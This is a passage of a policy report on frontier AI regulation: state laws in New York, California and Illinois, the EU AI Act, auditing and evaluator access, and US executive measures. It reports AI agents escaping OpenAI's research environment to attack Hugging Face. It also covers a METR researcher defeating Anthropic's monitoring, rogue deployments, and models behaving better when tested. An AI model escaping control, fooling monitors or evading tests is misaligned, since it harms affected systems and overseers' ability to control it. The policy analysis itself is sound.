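Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. The final version moved the law closer to California's but kept some marked differences, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

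The New York and California laws differ mainly in their regulators. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office whose only task is to carry out the law, and large developers pay its costs in proportionate shares. California's SB 53 gives the work to an emergency office with many other duties and doesn't charge developers for it. New York's office can also write rules, including new requirements to report or publish information, so it could ask for more without new legislation if the first frameworks are vague. California's office may write rules only to let developers satisfy the state's requirements by meeting an equivalent federal reporting standard.

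New York also forbids a large developer to develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and anything else the office asks for on the form. This differs from licensing because the law gives the office no power to refuse a filing on the ground that a model is dangerous. A company that does not file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a large developer.

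*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the Illinois act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require developers to hire an independent auditor. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also required outside scrutiny, but according to CSIS, legislators removed that requirement before the bills became law, in New York after fierce opposition.

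Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the annual audits that large developers must commission from January 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, reports any material departures from the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

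The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. A developer with a lax framework could pass by following it. The audit is still useful, because otherwise the state would learn of a broken promise only from the developer, an employee or an accident. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, since financial auditors lack knowledge of AI safety and many AI safety researchers have never done a formal audit.

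Illinois also sends incident reports directly to the official who can sue. In California, reports go first to the emergency office. New York's office must consider forwarding its reports to the Attorney General but doesn't have to forward them. In terms of the chain of clearances theory, Illinois has removed one clearance between a report and a lawsuit.

All three laws require smaller frontier developers to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. To punish a smaller one, a state would have to use a more general law. This may not matter much while training a frontier model is very expensive, but it could if training becomes cheap enough for companies with little revenue to pass the computing threshold.

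The state laws are similar enough to weaken a main argument for federal pre-emption, which is that one standard should replace what Levi and colleagues described as an emerging patchwork of state rules. Latham & Watkins told developers that a company ready for the California and New York laws would need only modest adjustments to comply with most of the Illinois law. The audit is the only large new requirement in Illinois.

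### Employees as a source of information

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a developer has broken its framework. SB 53 bars developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

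The protection is strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A court can make the developer pay the employee's legal fees and can stop the retaliation while the case continues.

Few people qualify for whistleblower protection, however, because a covered employee must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments removed contractors, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis, although contractors may well see problems that permanent staff miss. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that such amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards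 that industry critics had wanted.

"Illusion" is too strong a word, because employees outside the safety team can still report a breach of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place. But that law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. An engineer who reports something dangerous but legal has much less protection, and because developers write their own frameworks, much dangerous conduct could be legal.

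The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, and CSIS singles it out for the omission. But New York's labour law already protects employees, and many contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an engineer outside the safety team may be better protected in New York than in California. The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copied California's ban on retaliation and its narrow definition of a covered employee, but not its rules on the burden of proof.

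### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers much more than transparency. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents without undue delay, and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. American developers must comply if they put their models on the European market.

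The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do these things, so the European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with advice from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary. A developer that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and one that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

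Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, as in America. They send the full documents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but the public may see only a summary. The AI Office therefore receives more material than California's office does, though European journalists may see less than American ones.

The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It counts the theft of a model's weights as a cybersecurity breach even if no one has been hurt, a case that all three American laws leave out.

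The AI Office has far stronger powers than any state office. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel can alert the office to a model it thinks poses a systemic risk. The Commission can then ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

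A provider that breaks the rules, refuses information or ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard first, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel or change the fine.

The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until a year later. During that year, the AI Office could ask for their cooperation. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

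The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, made larger changes to other parts of the Act. Its main delay is to the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. The Commission's original proposal did not change the duties of model providers or the August 2026 date when the Commission's powers over those providers would begin. The Commission also proposed extending the AI Office's work to AI systems that a provider builds on its own model.

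By December 2026 the Commission had held its full powers for four months. An investigation would normally start with requests for documents and might go on to technical tests, so it is too early to judge from results whether the office will use those powers firmly. The office would also need enough skilled staff to do so.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first serious test of SB 53 was an incident that its reporting rules don't seem to cover. In July 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI says it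 learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it days later.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quoted him as saying that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

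The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, without their usual safeguards, in an environment they could break out of. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page. Both apply to businesses of every kind and are much older than SB 53. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called that a mistake.

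The Act's list of critical safety incidents helps explain the gap. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack counts only if it causes harm on the scale set by the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The category closest to the escape is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it. A company's lawyer could argue equally well that the escape had to be reported or that it did not.

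California's legislators had considered a wider rule. According to the State Assembly's analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to cover only those that cause harm. Under the earlier wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control in which nobody was hurt. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

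Other parts of SB 53 fit the allegations better. A large developer must have and follow a framework that covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It also must not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If that assurance was about catastrophic risk and a court found it false, OpenAI might also have broken SB 53, unless it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

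Bonta has good reason to prefer the older unfair competition and nuisance laws to SB 53. SB 53 allows him to seek a fine, while under the older laws he is asking the court for an injunction that could force OpenAI to change how it runs its experiments. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of both misleading and endangering the public, and a fine for a misleading statement would address only part of that.

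The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect, so neither state has had anything to enforce. Once in effect, they will have the same gap as California's law, because both copied its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word.

### The fines and a developer's revenue

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. At $20 billion a year, the largest SB 53 fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.005 per cent of revenue, or about 26 minutes' worth. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be $600 million, or about eleven days' worth.

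A delayed release can cost more than the California fine. OpenAI takes in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. Suppose its safety framework required one more day of testing before the release of a model that would add 2 per cent to daily revenue. The extra day would cost the company $1.1 million, so a manager who thought only about money would skip the test and pay the fine, even if the state was certain to catch the company.

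Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, but even $10 million is only 0.05 per cent of OpenAI's annual revenue. Setting a fixed sum weakened the penalty more than the cut did, because a fixed sum shrinks relative to a company's revenue as the company grows. Even for the smallest developer in the "large" class, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than one day's revenue.

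SB 53 caps the fine for each violation but does not explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a year of ignoring a safety framework as one violation or as many. A hundred violations would cost up to $100 million, or 0.5 per cent of $20 billion. The 3 per cent in Europe is also a ceiling, and the Commission has to keep a fine proportionate to the breach.

Besides paying money, a company that lost a lawsuit would be publicly found to have misled people about safety, and it might lose customers, particularly governments. But that pressure comes mostly from publicity, so a developer that expects no one to find out has little reason to fear it.

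### Can disclosure stop a dangerous model?

A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still release a dangerous model. It might publish a framework that allows a high level of risk, then find that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the framework permitted the release, the developer could summarise the finding in its transparency report and start selling the model the same day. The Act gives neither the emergency office nor the Attorney General the power to stop the release.

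Supporters of disclosure accept this but reply that disclosure makes later action possible. The case against OpenAI gives them some support, because the state's argument relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances. A company that had promised nothing would have been harder to accuse of breaking its word. Bonta has since gone further, introducing a bill with a state senator to slow the development of AI with "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

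But SB 53 played little visible part in either step. Hugging Face noticed the attack, and Bonta used a subpoena to get information from OpenAI. OpenAI's summaries of its internal risks might have warned the state, but they are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether they mentioned the danger or whether anyone at the emergency office acted on them. The new bill looks more like a response to alarm over the incident than the result of a year spent carefully reading such summaries.

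Disclosure is also slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. Even New York's 72-hour deadline would have allowed OpenAI to report it after it had ended, and the 72 hours would have started only when OpenAI had reason to believe that something was wrong. Bonta then needed about four months to reach court, which is quick for a lawsuit but would be far too slow a response to an engineered virus or a model that was copying itself to other computers.

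The reply is more convincing for slower dangers. If developers gradually weaken their frameworks as competition grows, the published versions will show it, and a legislature will have time to respond. Disclosure also looks better when compared with the alternatives available to American states. A legislator who held out for a licensing law in 2025 would probably have ended up with no law, since Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53. Illinois then built on the laws of California and New York and added the audit that both had dropped.

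A legislature can combine disclosure with a power to intervene, as the EU has done. The EU's AI Office can read a developer's report, test the model and ask the developer to withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a large fine.

States could make disclosure faster and more useful without going that far. They could require a report whenever a developer loses control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt, and set penalties as a share of revenue. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in other states and abroad. Two other states have adopted the law's definition of an incident, which fits that view. New York may be able to correct the definition's effects soonest, because its new office can add reporting requirements by rule and could ask developers to report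 escapes like the one in July without waiting for the legislature.

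## Who would test the models, and who would pay the testers?

Developers themselves run most of the tests that state-mandated disclosures depend on. Instead, a government agency could test the models, a developer could hire an auditor, or the government could authorise private testers and inspect their work. These arrangements differ in who chooses the tester and who pays, and both affect how far anyone should trust the results.

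### How each arrangement works

If a government agency does the testing, the developer gives it access to a finished model before release and information about the model's training and safeguards. The agency's staff try to get dangerous help from the model, such as advice on making a pathogen, and check whether the safeguards stop them. They then report to the developer, the public or an official who can hold back the release, depending on the law. Taxpayers usually pay, although a legislature can pass the cost on to developers, as New York's did for its new office. The United States has a testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute.

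Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons that few private firms have, but there may be nobody who can correct their mistakes. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency sets the classified standard for the most capable models and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that no outsider with technical expertise could catch a mistake. She wanted federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for funding. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

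If the developer hires an auditor, as Illinois will require from 2028, it chooses the firm, agrees a fee, and gives the firm's staff access to its documents and perhaps its models. The state needs few experts of its own, but it has little control over how thorough the audit is.

If the government authorises private testers, it decides what they must be able to do, licenses the organisations that qualify and inspects them afterwards. Developers have to use a licensed tester, which American proposals often call an independent verification organisation. Developers may still pay the fees, but the tester also has to satisfy the government, which can withdraw its licence.

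### Regulatory markets

The most detailed plan for authorised private testers is the "regulatory market". Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In June, Amodei listed it as one way to organise the compulsory tests he wanted.

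Hadfield and Clark start from two failings in current AI policy. Governments don't know enough to write detailed technical rules, so they leave the details to companies and industry standards bodies. Those bodies then decide how much risk the public should bear, although voters didn't choose them. Hadfield and Clark don't object to all private standards. When the Franklin Institute, a private body, developed standards for steam boilers in 1836, people already agreed that riverboat explosions should be prevented. They disagree much more about which AI risks are acceptable.

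Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, described a division of labour that would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome. For biological weapons, it might be that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a weapon than existing tools other than AI already do.
2. Private companies or nonprofits design tests and technical requirements to achieve that outcome, and apply to the government for a licence.
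3. Every developer must sign up with a licensed provider and meet its requirements. A developer in good standing with its provider is in good standing with the government, and one without a provider faces penalties.
4. The government demands data from the providers and checks whether their methods achieve the outcome.
5. If a provider fails, or takes bribes, the government suspends or revokes its licence.

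Several providers would compete in each field. Hadfield expects competition to attract investment in better tests, which she thinks governments can't produce alone. Competition also makes the threat of revocation believable, since developers could switch to another provider. The closest American precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, has no competitors. It is a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

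Providers might compete by being lenient. Hadfield accepts that they will want to make their services cheap and undemanding, and she sees this as partly a benefit. Under her proposal, a provider would lose all its customers if the government found that it missed the required outcome. She argues that private regulators are probably no easier for industry to capture than public ones, whose officials often hope for jobs in the industry and depend on politicians for their budgets.

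Hadfield's safeguard works well where failure is visible. A government can compare the accidents of self-driving cars with those of human drivers. But a provider with a poor test for biological weapons could go years without an engineered pandemic exposing the flaw. The government would have to evaluate the test directly, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to supply. Hadfield acknowledges that everything depends on the government's ability to regulate the providers. She thinks this would be easier than regulating developers directly, because there would be fewer providers and they would have to share their data.

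The market might also be too small. Khan counted only about five frontier developers. If three providers shared them, a provider with two clients might lose half its income by failing one of them. The government would hesitate to revoke a provider's licence if the other two had no spare staff. Hadfield says the law would have to ensure that the market is large enough for competition, that developers can switch providers easily, and that providers stay independent of developers. Providers could gain scale by testing AI products in other industries, but a firm that is good at checking hiring software may not know enough about viruses to test frontier models.

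*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the same idea and proposes that private bodies do most of the standard-setting, testing and monitoring. The plan relies partly on AI agents to help small teams do far more than they can now. That could ease a shortage of testers, but someone would then have to check the agents.

### When a company picks its own auditor

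An auditor that wants a developer to rehire it has a reason to be lenient. The developer can influence the audit without offering a bribe or even complaining, by choosing a firm known for being easy to work with. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer there can still replace an auditor it found too strict.

One remedy is for a regulator to assign the auditors, so that developers cannot shop around. Developers can also pay into a common fund, from which every auditor receives a set fee. A second team can repeat some of the tests to catch auditors who misreport. A regulator can also rate auditors by how accurate their findings prove to be, and give more work to the accurate ones. Anthropic's framework mentions assignment, pooled money and ratings, but leaves them optional.

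Good experimental evidence for several of these remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment on 473 plants there. The state's pollution regulator helped to run the study from the start, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which funds policy evaluations.

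The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to new audit rules. Each of these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians later repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old rules, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. They reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when 59 per cent actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in the readings, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

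This is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects what they report. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. A legislature that copied only the common fund might not get the same results.

The remedies may also work less well for AI. In Gujarat, a second technician could probe the same chimney and expect a similar reading, but two competent, honest teams might disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer. Random assignment also requires a pool of auditors. Plants in Gujarat had reason to fear failing an audit because the regulator had the power to punish them. Honest AI audits might change little in states where fines are small.

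### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei uses as his model for an AI regulator, lets the companies it regulates do some of its checking. Under a programme that Congress required, some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, examine the company's designs on the FAA's behalf.

They did so for the 737 MAX, which had a new flight-control feature called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. In both of the MAX's fatal crashes, a single sensor failed and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, as Fortune (2020) reported. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had evidence of the danger from its own tests years earlier. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS switched on by mistake. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler.

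Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found several cases in which authorised representatives did not give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer, according to AirInsight. In 2016 one representative raised concerns about MCAS inside Boeing, but the company did not make adequate design changes and the FAA did not hear of the concerns. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe", as quoted by Good Morning America.

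A panel of outside safety experts defended the FAA's certification process, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The panel wanted some changes but warned against dismantling delegation, which it considered part of why American aviation is so safe. This defence is reasonable, since the FAA delegated checks on many aircraft that did not crash. The MAX is evidence against one form of delegation, in which the person with doubts works for the manufacturer and can take them to a manager instead of the regulator.

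An AI law could reduce that danger by requiring evaluators to report any serious risk directly to the regulator. A reporting rule would do less to address DeFazio's remark. Illinois's auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework, but a developer could comply with both and still produce a dangerous model.

### What outside evaluators can see today

METR probably has more access to AI companies than any other evaluator. It is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Donors pay for most of its work. It doesn't accept money from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier developers, but the companies let it use their models for free.

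For a risk assessment in early 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The main finding, reported in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

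Anthropic widened this access in the autumn, announcing "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also said that evaluators should hold no shares in a developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to make them redact sensitive findings.

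It used that right heavily in November, when METR published an estimate that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the findings. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

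Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, disclose the redactions and say whether its findings relied on the redacted evidence.

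Even so, the access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that the private version of the report was less certain. It said the company might plausibly have passed two, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

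These reviews show independence, but METR works inside Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic can change the terms. Midway through the autumn assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

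A law could give evaluators a right of entry, so that they no longer depend on an invitation, and give the regulator a right to read their full reports. Anthropic said the redactions were made because competitors might benefit, but that doesn't justify withholding the evidence from officials bound to secrecy. Tax authorities read companies' confidential accounts on the same basis, as Hadfield noted when she proposed that developers disclose more to the state.

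Wider access would also give thieves more targets. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some publicly available models in March and probed its systems in May. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A regulator that licenses evaluators would have to inspect their computer security as well as their methods.

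### How many organisations could do this work?

METR's website lists 25 technical staff and seven people in operations, besides its leaders and policy staff. METR's *Updates* record that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has hundreds of thousands of employees, but probably few of them know how a model might cheat on a test. Anthropic has also held early talks with Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

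The autumn assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, and it covered one kind of risk at one company. Anthropic's framework covers four risks and calls for reports every six months. If each of five developers needed four such assessments twice a year, evaluators would have to complete 40 a year. At 27.5 person-weeks each, they would take 1,100 person-weeks, or about 24 people working 46 weeks a year.

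So the job would take almost all the technical staff METR lists, including many whose expertise is in the wrong field. That is still a small workforce, and money is available. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Finding the people quickly is the difficulty, and demand is about to rise. In a September accord with the White House, six companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators by 31 December 2026.

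Philanthropy avoids the conflict of interest that comes with developers' fees, and METR's record suggests that donations can pay for rigorous work. But donors can stop giving at any time, and a developer might object that METR's donors are already worried about AI. A compulsory levy on developers, paid out by someone else, would be steadier and easier to defend.

### Can a test show that a model is safe?

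A test that gets a dangerous answer out of a model proves that the danger exists. If the testers find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may have asked the wrong questions. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Scientists have no theory that predicts what a new model will do, as Hadfield stressed, so testers can't calculate what their tests missed, as an aircraft engineer might.

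Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thought it was too early to talk about verifying and auditing the risk of losing control of AI (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She argued that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and that good scores may only show that a company has trained its models to pass the tests. She also found most companies' safety claims too vague for an auditor to confirm or disprove. An official certificate could then do harm by leading people to mistake a guess for a measurement.

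Her argument has less force against tests for particular abilities. If skilled testers remove a model's safeguards, give it good tools and still can't get useful help with a weapon, their failure is real evidence that the model can't provide it, at least for a while. METR's finding about rogue deployments likewise described what agents could do in early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. A regulator could therefore accept a test result for a limited period and ask for a new one when it expires, or sooner if the developer makes the model materially more capable.

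The regulator could also require developers and evaluators to publish their evidence along with their verdicts. Cotra argued that publishing the evidence would let companies copy each other's safety methods, let independent scientists join the debate, and show everyone which evaluators were any good. METR's redacted assessment, published six weeks later, fell well short of her standard. A regulator could settle disputes over redactions, so that developers no longer decide alone what their competitors can learn.

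METR also prefers to examine a whole company at regular intervals instead of a single model when it is released. A developer may have used a model internally for months before releasing it. Periodic assessments can also cover the company's monitoring systems and unreleased models.

In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced models, which would not depend on good tests. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, each model's size and training data, the tests they had run and the dangers they knew of. They would not have to meet any standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, so the government could quickly halt a model's commercial use by suspending its registration. The register would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was running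 those models itself and had not put them on sale.

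## What can the White House and the companies do without a new law?

Congress passed no law on frontier AI in 2026, but the Trump administration kept several of the most capable models away from most customers for part of the summer. It used a 2018 export law against Anthropic and asked OpenAI to hold back its models. In the autumn, the administration signed a voluntary accord with six companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic each suspended some of their own work. Most of these measures took days or weeks to arrange, whereas a statute can take years.

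### The order of 2 June

The administration at first left AI developers largely alone. That changed partly because of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is good at finding software flaws. According to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026), Mythos partly inspired a draft order on AI safety, which Trump then backed away from. He signed a milder version on 2 June. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the signed order allows 30 days for a voluntary government review of each new model, down from 90 in the draft.

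The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the review, which would run as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
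2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and officials together choose "trusted partners", which receive the model before everyone else.

The head start is meant to let organisations such as hospitals and water companies look for holes in their own software before attackers get a similar tool. The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would check newly found flaws and distribute the patches. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public might wait longer than a month.

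Every step is voluntary, so a developer could skip the review, and officials who found something alarming on the 29th day could only ask for more time. Under section 3(c), they may not use the review as authority to require a licence. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so the NSA would have no reason to designate a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company with a complaint about the review could not sue under it.

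### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later the administration imposed a compulsory licence on one company. This did not violate the June order because section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under that section, and the Commerce Department relied on other laws.

Anthropic put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, on public sale on 9 June. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it had no technical way to block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

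Lutnick acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the models' safeguards, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*. Without the safeguards, a user could reportedly have the models find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recounts that Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other developers' models shared them.

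Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, in which Commerce privately tells one exporter that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The department has often used such letters to control chip sales to China. Lutnick claimed two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

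The law firm Mayer Brown found little precedent for using either ground in this way. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, it had also told companies that letting a customer use software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The rules on military intelligence also concern particular countries, whereas Lutnick's requirement applied regardless of a person's nationality or any tie to intelligence work. The firm accepted that the danger had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

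By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to have the letter struck down, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. If the customer wins, the administration will lose the strongest tool it has used against a released model. If the government wins on a broad reading of the law, it could require licences for many AI services that have foreign users.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, writing that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Anthropic then supplied the model to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not cover Fable 5, but a successor, Fable 5.2, was public by November, when the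 independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it above every other public model.

### The request to OpenAI

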